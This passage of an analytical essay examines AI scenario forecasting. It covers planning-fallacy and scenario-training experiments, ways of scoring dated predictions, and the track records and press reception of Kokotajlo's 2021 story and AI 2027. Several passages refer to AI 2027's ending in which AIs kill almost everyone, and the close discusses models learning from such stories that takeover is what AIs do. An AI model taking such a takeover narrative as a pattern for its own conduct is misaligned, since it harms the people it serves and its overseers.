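| Worst case | 48.6 days | 49% |
| Actual result | 55.5 days | |

The third row shows that even the students' worst-case dates were too early for about half of them, so they must have underestimated how badly things could go. The second row alone wouldn't prove that they judged badly. If they were reporting their most likely finishing times, and delays could be much longer than time savings, fewer than half of them should have finished by the predicted date. In the lognormal example given earlier, only 21% of the probability comes before the mode.

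In further experiments, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. The students mostly talked about their plans for the task and seldom mentioned earlier projects or possible obstacles. Recalling earlier projects alone didn't remove their optimism. It went away when they also had to describe how the current task could plausibly take as long as the earlier ones had.

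Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) then tested whether people would predict more accurately if they had to imagine things going wrong. Participants wrote optimistic, pessimistic and realistic scenarios for their own tasks. The realistic scenarios resembled the optimistic ones, and participants mostly disregarded the pessimistic ones when making their predictions, apparently because they found them implausible. Writing a pessimistic scenario as an exercise may therefore have no effect on a person's predictions. The result also limits the claim that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, since these participants imagined delays and still dismissed them.

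A scenario built from plausible next steps is much like a student's plan. Tversky and Kahneman had already warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A chip factory can open on schedule in just one way, but a strike, a fire, a lawsuit, a missing part or something nobody thought of could delay it. The writer has good reason to leave out each of these delays, because each is unlikely, but leaving out all of them makes the factory in the scenario open too early.

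This error adds to the arithmetical one that Jørgensen described, of adding up most likely durations. Suppose a writer has three stages with a true mean of two years each, but optimism makes her believe the mean is 1.5. Adding the means correctly gives her 4.5 years instead of 6. A simulation based on the same beliefs also gives 4.5, because it draws from durations that are already too short.

The planning fallacy experiments don't directly support critics who see the fallacy in AI 2027, because the students were predicting their own work. When Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked observers to predict how long other people would take, the observers tended to overestimate the time. A writer outside the AI companies is an observer too. She can still adopt the companies' optimism if she copies their product roadmaps into her story, and she may come to see the story's schedule as her own plan.

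The fix that worked for the students is easy to adapt. For each milestone, the writer looks up how long similar steps took in the past, then writes a version of the story in which this one takes as long. If she can't plausibly explain why the step would take that long, she may have a real reason to expect faster progress.

### When several scenarios help

The best argument for scenarios is that they may counter another well-known error, overconfidence. Ranges that people expect to contain the true value 90% of the time usually contain it much less often. Paul Schoemaker (1993), a decision psychologist and scenario planning practitioner, found in experiments that working with several scenarios could widen these ranges. He argued that the method uses one bias to counteract another. Details make scenarios seem more probable than they are, which leads people to take seriously some outcomes they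 had ignored out of overconfidence.

Tetlock's result is compatible with Schoemaker's, although the two seem to conflict. Schoemaker's participants gave a range for a quantity, and if a range is too narrow, almost anything that widens it will improve it. Tetlock's experts gave separate probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, and their totals were about 100% to begin with. Imagining scenarios raised every probability, which pushed the totals above 100% and made the forecasts worse. A team that wants a range of dates for an AI milestone could therefore benefit from writing an early and a late scenario, but it should be more careful about using scenarios to estimate the probability of each of five futures.

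The largest test of scenario thinking supports the same conclusion. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments run during a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Some forecasters worked alone, some could see others' predictions, and some worked in teams. The comparison covered about 1,600 people and 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

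Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

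Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant, though the evidence for the second was weaker (p = 0.026). For questions that stayed open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues also report average scores at different stages. They used a version of the quadratic score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

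| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training was almost as good as probability training in the first week and made no difference in the middle period. Perhaps imagining alternatives helps most when a question is new and little news is available. That would be encouraging for long-range scenarios, where forecasters are always in that position. But the gaps are small, and the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average over the tournament's two years. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

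The training was also quite different from reading or writing a narrative. It included the warnings one would draw from Tetlock's results, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from imagining futures and how much from the warnings.

### The missing experiment

Most of this evidence comes from students who made a single judgment after reading a sentence or imagining an event for a few minutes. AI 2027 takes hours to read and gives reasons and sources, and its readers may already have strong opinions. Its effect could be larger than in the experiments, because it has far more detail, or smaller, because its length gives readers more chances to object. The experiments also measure judgments right after the task, but a planner needs to know what she will believe six months later.

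No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read a full AI scenario and measured their probabilities before and after. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) concerns a related subject, adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Arguing with an opponent is very different from reading a story, so results on debates wouldn't settle how scenarios affect probability judgments.

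No one appears to have compared a most likely narrative with sampled ones either. The experiment would be fairly cheap. A forecaster would write down her odds for 20 events, such as a major incident or a licensing law, and use them to produce a most likely path and five sampled paths. Each participant would read the most likely path, one sampled path, all five sampled paths, or only the table of odds, and then estimate the probability of each event without looking back.

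The existing results suggest that readers of the most likely path will underestimate the probability of surprises it leaves out, while readers of one sampled path will overestimate the probability of those it contains. Readers of all five sampled paths might overestimate the probability of nearly everything, as Tetlock's experts did, unless they also have to count how many of the paths contain each event.

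## Track records: dated narratives scored against events

Nobody has run that experiment, but several dated AI scenarios are now old enough to check against events. The best known is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, which appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

### Thirty-five predictions from 2021

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the predictions in the story's first three years as right, wrong or in between. The grader included every sentence that could reasonably count as a prediction, even a remark that hype was building.

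| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The last row totals the yearly rows. (The original has 8 and 6, but the correct sums are 9 and 7.) Accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead, as expected, but the counts are small. If the true rate had been the same in 2022 and 2024, chance alone would produce a fall this large about one time in nine.

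The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Every prediction marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear mistakes were all in speculative claims. Two of the most impressive correct predictions were that AI revenue in 2023 would cover training costs within about a year, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader had the impression that technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI could do.

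On the same scale, an earlier report gave the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov an average of 0.82 out of 2 for correctness. Kokotajlo got 1.43 (1.34 when calculated from the yearly rows). These scores are weak evidence of who was the better forecaster, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo three at most.

### A correct result by the wrong route

In 2026, Kokotajlo went through the story again with Collier. He felt he had predicted the main transitions, from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to models that reason in writing before they answer, and then to agents. He had also predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

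AI propaganda was his largest miss. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet so far that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate technology. He isn't sure why this didn't happen. He suggests that technology companies may have lost interest in steering political debate, or that the propaganda may exist but nobody has measured it. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He wrongly expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, and hadn't worked out that processing the images would cost a lot and bring in little revenue.

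He also underestimated some changes. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he says the actual number is already in the billions.

Kokotajlo's prediction about agents is hard to grade. He expected agents that browse the web and use a computer by 2025, and they arrived. But in his story, companies build them by training language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. Companies actually trained them on maths, coding and web research, and an AI had already played Diplomacy well in 2022. A point forecast of "agents by 2025" would be a hit, but a narrative is supposed to explain how things come about, so half a mark seems fairer.

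A hit rate also doesn't count events that a story leaves out. Kokotajlo remarks that conservatives didn't build their own internet; Elon Musk bought Twitter instead. The story doesn't mention the purchase, so a grader has no claim about it to mark wrong. To catch omissions, a grader could list the most important events of the period without looking at the story, then count how many it contains.

### AI 2027 and its pace score

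*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, reports that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace and that most qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
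| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

A pace of 1 means that a measure is moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. Growing from there to $500 billion takes about two months in the story but took OpenAI about six, so the pace for valuation is roughly a third. The team estimates a pace for each measure and averages the results.

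The story's takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At the average pace, 65% of the story's, those 21 months become 32, which moves the beginning to December 2027. On this basis, the AI Futures Project puts the whole takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as the team expects.

A note added in July 2026 revised the pace to "more like 75%", and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the change comes from the method, because the August grading leaves out older predictions. These include the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had risen much more slowly than the story predicted, and the computing figures for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Dropping the benchmark scores raises the estimate and dropping the computing figures lowers it, so it is hard to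 say how much of the rise reflects faster progress. Leaving out old predictions makes sense for someone who wants to know where AI stands now, but a track record should keep them.

### What a single pace figure hides

The 65% depends on how the team weighted its measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The pace was between 58% and 66% when averaged by category, but averaging by prediction gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred categories because most of its uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, but publishing 84% would have been equally reasonable.

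Revised starting points can also distort the score. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the story's authors explained why the speedup of software research from AI had a pace of only 17%. The team had mostly changed its estimate of how large the speedup was, and much less its estimate of how fast it was growing. Suppose a story has the speedup rising from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, but later research shows that it was 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. It grew by 0.2, as predicted, but has only reached the story's starting point, so the pace is zero. The AI Futures Project says it set its original figure before METR's study of how AI tools affected programmers' speed, which found a slowdown.

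The score for METR's time horizons depends on which forecast is graded. Progress was 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the team's timelines model, but 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph the team originally published. The first figure is the right one for testing whether the model works, and the second for judging what readers were told.

Events that aren't on a curve can't be scored by pace. In the story, China's government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power. In August 2026 the authors called this part "more of a miss". They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as the story's leading company is by then. But they found the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. China's best models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the story.

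The gradings also cover only the easier, trend-based part of the story. The much faster progress from 2027 on, which made the story famous, hasn't come up for grading yet.

Later evidence is mixed. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and found that the length of real research tasks AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than in AI 2027. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. If he is right, a pace score that relies on benchmarks makes the scenario look more accurate than it is, because the scenario depends on AIs doing a company's actual research. But in the same month, the blogger Zvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, had moved their dates earlier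 after a new report from METR.

### Scoring a path, an ensemble and a list of probabilities

A hit rate gives a confident claim and a guess the same weight. AI 2027 includes a tentative guess that Vance will win the 2028 election. If he doesn't, that error will count as much as a mistake about computing power.

The Brier score and the log score take confidence into account. The Brier score is the quadratic score averaged over all the events. The log score is the surprise, in bits, of what happened. Lower is better for both, and both are "proper" scores, meaning a forecaster gets her best expected result by stating what she believes.

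Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for five independent events in 2027. She writes down the most likely path and also samples 20 paths. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Probability | Most likely path | Sampled paths with the event | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | 90% | Yes | 18 of 20 | Yes |
| AI revenue doubles | 70% | Yes | 13 of 20 | Yes |
| Tighter chip controls | 60% | Yes | 13 of 20 | No |
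| A major incident | 30% | No | 5 of 20 | Yes |
| A US–China treaty | 10% | No | 1 of 20 | No |

To score the path, she treats "yes" as 100% and "no" as 0%. To score the ensemble, she uses the share of paths that contain each event.

| Forecast | Right, counting anything above 50% as "yes" | Brier score | Log score per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | Infinite |
| Ensemble of 20 paths | 3 of 5 | 0.22 | 0.87 bits |
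| Stated probabilities | 3 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.78 bits |
| 50% for everything | None | 0.25 | 1 bit |

The first three have the same hit rate. The path has a worse Brier score than a forecaster who assigns 50% to everything, and its log score is infinite because it assigned zero probability to two events that happened. These scores are harsh on a writer who never claimed certainty, so she should publish her confidence in each claim for graders to score.

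Scoring by hit rate also discourages sampling. If the forecaster's odds are accurate, the most likely path will get 76% of these events right on average and a single sampled path 66%, although both come from the same beliefs. This disadvantage shrinks with more paths. Estimating an event's probability p from n sampled paths adds p(1 − p)/n to its expected Brier score. For these five events, the addition averages 0.17 with one path and less than 0.01 with 20. The log score needs a precaution, because an event that appears in none of the paths gets a probability of zero. The writer can score the odds she drew from, or add one imaginary path with the event and one without, which turns 0 out of 20 into 1 out of 22.

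When events depend on one another, the log score can cover a whole path. The scorer takes the negative log of the probability the forecast gave to each event, given the events before it, and adds these up. The total is the negative log of the path's joint probability. But if a writer has published only one path, with the odds at each step, her forecast can be scored this way only up to and including the first step where events depart from it, because her later odds assume something that didn't happen.

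### Older lists of predictions

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright reported that a panel had rated fewer than half of these forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications.

The words "very likely" make this record worse than it looks. If Kahn and Wiener had put 80% on every item and exactly half had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.34. Putting 50% on every item would have given a better score of 0.25. Decades of steady improvement in chips probably explain much of their success with computers, and trends also supported Kokotajlo's technical predictions. That is some reason to trust the technical parts of an AI scenario more than the political parts.

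Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight to foresight*, took a broader sample, using software and manual checks to find predictions in 203 articles that a futures journal published between 2013 and 2022. They found 214 dated events, of which 52 were due by the end of 2023. They declined to mark each one right or wrong, but report that only a few happened exactly as expected. Many went in the expected direction but fell short, many others did not happen, and a smaller number went the opposite way.

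One article forecast that 90% of the world's population would have access to mobile broadband by 2020, and 93% did. Forecasts of the number of connected devices that year were 25, 50 and 75 billion, but the actual number was 10 to 12 billion. Barbosa and colleagues point out that some events came from contradictory scenarios in the same article, so they could not all have happened. Contrasting scenarios are meant to describe different outcomes, so counting those events as errors would penalize authors for using the method as intended.

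About three-quarters of the 214 events fell in round years such as 2030 and 2050. The paper suggests that researchers may round their dates, perhaps for effect. A scenario writer who needs a date for a milestone may round it too, and a grader who insists on the exact year will then mark down a reasonable estimate.

Lists of short-range predictions aren't obviously more accurate. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the following year. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a strict hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The 2021 story did slightly better while predicting further ahead, but the comparison is unfair because the story includes sentences that were easy to get right, like the one about hype, while each prediction in the report is a specific event with a deadline.

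### Panels that gave probabilities

Most forecasters who gave numbers on AI have recently underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute has similarly concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress.

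A survey of forecasts for 2025 fits this picture only partly. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group against changing their views much in response to the overshoot.

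Individual forecasters find it hard to keep up too. One made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March the one for METR's time horizon already looked too cautious (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

So far, events seem to have moved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted and faster than most panels predicted. This doesn't show which format works better, because AI 2027 and the panels covered different questions. A fair test would extract a scenario's dated claims on the day it is published and ask a panel for the probability of each.

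### One remembered success

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right" in 2021, then lists exceptions, including the chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also helped write AI 2027, so he had a stake in the earlier story's reputation.

The larger problem is that people remember a story because it came true. Kokotajlo wrote his for a workshop where others were writing stories too. If 20 people each write one, and each story has a 5% chance of looking impressive five years later by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Failed predictions are easier to forget. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and one person's estimate of a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem,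 one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

Luck probably doesn't explain all of Kokotajlo's success, since he got several separate transitions roughly right. When Collier asked how much this should raise her trust in AI 2027, he said the amount was certainly not zero, but not infinite either. AI 2027 is easier to get right than his earlier scenario because it extends fewer years ahead, but harder because it covers more technological change.

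Selection bias is less of a concern for AI 2027 because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. Its score is therefore less biased evidence about the method than the 2021 story's hit rate, even though progress has run at 65% of the predicted pace.

### Predictions that succeed or fail together

Kokotajlo's 35 predictions come from one story, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If AI had stalled in 2022, he would have been wrong about revenue, training runs and agents. If the average correlation between his predictions is 0.2, the usual formula for effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 35/7.8, so they provide about as much evidence as four or five independent predictions.

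Forecasts by different people can share a cause too. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Their forecasts all look good after a year of fast progress and bad after a slow one.

Of the 52 events in the futures journal, 29 were due in 2020, so the pandemic disturbed more than half of the sample at once. International tourism, for example, was predicted to reach 1.4 billion arrivals that year but fell to about 407 million. Another four events are successive steps in a single biofuel law.

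One bad input can make a forecast of a date wrong, however good the others are. According to Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's earlier timelines model, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on companies' spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243. The model's date was far off, even though two correct inputs out of three would be a respectable hit rate.

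### How much depends on the grader

In his 2021 story, Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier's review counted it as an error because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

The grader spent about an hour on that evaluation, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. An AI model, o3-mini, did badly when given the same task. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030, which could not yet be checked.

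Barbosa and colleagues checked their biofuel predictions against data from the wrong country. The required shares, from 8% in 2015 to 15% in 2018, match a Finnish law, but the figures they used for the check come from the Annual Energy Outlook, which covers the United States.

Loosely worded predictions leave the grader more room for judgment. The State of AI Report had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard, and counted this as a hit when the model Kimi K3 came first in a web development ranking, while noting that the lead was on one task and not overall. In 2026 it graded ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so half the record depends on how much a partial hit counts. The State of AI Report itself tells readers to be suspicious of partial hits.

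The choice of denominator can matter as much. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades another AI narrative, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. The scorecard rates three claims as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The success rate is therefore three out of four if the last two groups are excluded, and three out of eight if they are included. The scorecard also states what evidence would change each grade, which more graders should do.

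Some claims can't be graded yet. Another reader of the AI 2027 grading pointed out that nobody can confirm that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Public attention to AI, the scenario's worst quantitative error, posed a milder version of this problem. The chosen survey showed no increase, but the grading judges that people were plainly paying more attention and raises the possibility that another measure would have been better. A writer can settle most of this at publication by listing the claims she wants graded, with a probability and a data source for each, and naming an outside grader.

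## How readers took AI 2027

AI 2027 came out in April 2025 with a dated claim in its title but no probability beside it, so readers had to guess how confident the team was. Some overestimated it, and when the team later changed its dates, several newspapers reported that it had withdrawn the forecast.

### What the authors believed at publication

The 2027 in the title was originally Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, here meaning AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He held that median from late 2022 through January 2025. In February, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mostly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's research for the project's timelines forecast. The AGI medians below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

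| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So Lifland wrote the first draft of a story set in 2027 at a time when he considered AGI by 2038 an even bet.

Alexander announced the finished scenario on Astral Codex Ten under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that other team members, himself included, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. Forecasts that spring on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold had a similar gap between mode and median, peaking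 around the end of 2027 with a median in 2031.

All of this was public, but readers could easily miss it. The introduction to *AI 2027* called the story the team's "best guess" and left the difference between mode and median to the first footnote. Readers who are given a date as a best guess have no reason to suspect that the forecaster expects a later one.

### Why the story kept its dates

The team considered moving the scenario's events back by about a year but decided against rewriting it. Kokotajlo later said that a new date wouldn't have changed the story's implications, and that they would have changed the date if their timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. Alexander wrote that the date would be "annoying to change".

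He was probably right about the work. In the story, the committee decides whether to slow down in October 2027. Moving that decision to a year later would have put it a few weeks before a presidential election, so the authors would have had to rethink what the White House does, the computing figures and the state of the Chinese project.

That explains why AI 2027 kept its dates, but the introduction needed only one more sentence to say that the team's medians were later. One author agreed soon after publication that they perhaps should have signalled this more strongly, but he worried that more caveats would have made them less credible to readers who aren't used to caveats. The trade-off was real, though the team lost some credibility anyway when readers discovered the difference between the dates and the medians themselves.

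On 22 November 2025, the team added a note near the top of the page explaining that none of them knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". "Somewhat" fits Kokotajlo's gap of one year but understates Lifland's gap of four.

### Later medians read as a retraction

The AI Futures Project published its new timelines model at the end of December 2025, and news stories followed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a story from the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc, claimed that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and that the authors "are going back on their predictions". In AI 2027, the AIs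 kill almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and this happens in 2030. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated the scenario as a schedule.

The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with a list of errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with the result the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That result is not a mode, and it is not necessarily the median of the forecast. Several articles presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view.

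Comparing the year in the title of AI 2027, which was a mode, with a later median exaggerates how much Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their minds. If a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's AGI date seems to slip by about three and a half years between the title and the median he held in January 2026. His median had moved by only two and a half years, because it was already a year later than the title when the scenario was published. For Lifland, the apparent delay is seven and a half years, but his median moved by three and a half.

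Even so, the journalists were right that the authors now expected AGI years later than they had before. The authors also accept that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* got much of this right. It described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines were already longer than that when it published AI 2027, but it still presented the change as a delay to a "doom timeline".

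Publishing a single path can't fully explain these errors. Readers mistook Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's views on the model's website, which had no story, let users change the inputs, and stated next to the graphs whose numbers they were. Lifland told AXRP that the team eventually made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, because journalists assumed the default inputs were his anyway. A forecaster who publishes a full distribution should therefore still expect readers to take one number from it and attribute it to the most famous author.

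The team had added the November note more than a month before these articles appeared, so it didn't prevent the errors either. But the authors chose the articles because they contained mistakes, and nobody has surveyed a sample of readers, so we don't know how common the misreading was. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news in 2025 that most people did not seem to think the story would definitely happen. Lifland thinks many readers correctly learned that AGI could come soon, while others fixated on 2027 itself, and he partly blames the title. He may be right, but readers saw the title together with the single path, the lively prose and the deaths of almost everyone. To isolate the title's effect, someone would have to give comparable readers the same story under different titles.

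### Objections to the single path

One critic, who shared most of the authors' fears, complained soon after AI 2027 was published that its story was unrealistically smooth. The critic argued that choosing the most plausible next step every time leads to the planning fallacy, because in reality something goes wrong, such as tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a criminal chief executive or a strict new law. A hardware breakthrough could speed things up, but by less than some of these events could slow them down. The critic also predicted that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly.

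Another reader defended the smooth version with an example. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nothing serious goes wrong and a 10% chance of each of eight obstacles. The path without an obstacle is then twice as likely as any other. But the same numbers also support the critic. If a writer treats "some obstacle delays the company by six months" as a single branch, that branch has an 80% chance, so she includes it. She can then pick one of the eight obstacles and tell readers that it stands for all of them.

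A more common complaint is that a long series of confident statements creates an illusion of certainty. The journalist Jasmine Sun raised this with Kokotajlo, and titotal had made a similar point about the graphs. Marcus repeats an argument that the future is very unlikely to go exactly as described. Kokotajlo agrees, but they dispute whether the story is worth publishing given those odds. Kokotajlo answers that it is one path in a branching tree, which others should help to fill in.

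Some forecasters object to writing scenarios at all. In January 2025, three months before AI 2027 appeared, one of them declined an invitation on an online forum to write one. He saw the future as "a cloud of uncertainty" that becomes harder to map with distance, and he feared that a story would make him look confident in a specific model when he was not. Another participant replied that people often think better about a specific story, and that writing one can expose assumptions that make no sense when spelled out. Kokotajlo added that he also expected a wide range of possibilities, so they did not disagree about that.

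That seems right about their beliefs, but it doesn't address the worry about how a story makes its writer look. A year later, newspapers were attributing to Kokotajlo a confidence he had never had. An ensemble would have suited both sides better than a single story or no story, because a few hundred sampled paths on one graph show a spread of outcomes, and anyone who wants a story can follow one of them.

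### Two endings and few alternatives

The team's remedy was to publish more than one path, starting with the two endings. Some coverage reflected them. On the podcast Interesting Times, host Ross Douthat said that "some kind of machine god" might be here by 2027 and lead either to a strange utopia or to our destruction. The Independent mentioned extinction as one outcome. But the Irish Examiner story mentioned only extinction in its opening, and in July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) still described AI 2027 as a report that predicted dire outcomes.

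AI 2027's two endings couldn't correct the misunderstanding about the date, because they share the same timeline until October 2027, when AI already surpasses people at AI research. A branch in which progress slows down in 2026 would have shown readers more of the team's uncertainty. In 2025 the team was planning two more endings that would branch off earlier, one of which became AI 2040.

The contest for alternative scenarios was meant to add branches by outside writers. Kokotajlo found most of the 15 or so entries weak. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that he was still disappointed by how few high-quality pieces had built on the scenario, although the public response had been larger than he expected, at about the 90th percentile of his forecast.

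Kokotajlo suspects that the people best able to write such scenarios work at AI companies and are too busy. He also thinks that many experts avoid publishing scenarios so that nobody can criticise their predictions later. The cost must have mattered too, since a prize of $2,500 would pay for very little of the work that AI 2027 took. Sun told him that she found all the research behind it intimidating.

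Kokotajlo advised critics to set a timer for three hours and write a scenario of their own, or to accept most of AI 2027 and write a new branch from the point where they disagree. The second option saves a lot of work, but a branch that starts in 2027 keeps AI 2027's dates for everything before that point. He most wanted to hear from optimists at AI companies, with at least a tenth of AI 2027's detail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published an account of the coming years on the day of the interview, and Kokotajlo was disappointed that it hardly covered how to make AI safe or who would control it.

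The AI Futures Project has since dealt with the date more directly. Its homepage shows each member's probability distribution for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and marks the dates from the plans in AI 2040 on the same graph. Readers can see that the forecasters disagree and that each gives some probability to many years.

### Human choice and self-fulfilling forecasts

Other critics, whose views jasmi.news summarises, say the format hides how much influence people have over AI, and that the authors' credentials make disaster seem inevitable. The story gives them some support. Ten thousand people protest in Washington, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause, but the outcome still depends on a vote by a small committee of officials and company executives.

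One defense is that AI 2027 is a prediction, and an honest prediction has to show protests failing if that is the expected outcome. Another is that it includes a hopeful ending, where one committee vote goes the other way. But neither ending shows a reader outside the committee anything she could do to change the result. AI 2040 answers this criticism better because governments choose its main events, although it too is mostly about the decisions of a few powerful people.

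Sun also asked whether AI 2027 could help bring about what it describes. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model might learn from the story that taking over is what AIs do. Kokotajlo compared this to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket. The engineers should remove them, but even then nobody should board the rocket, because the builders have shown how careless they are. The comparison is a good argument against trusting a company that careless, but it doesn't show that the story is harmless. Kokotajlo agreed that companies should remove the story from their training data.

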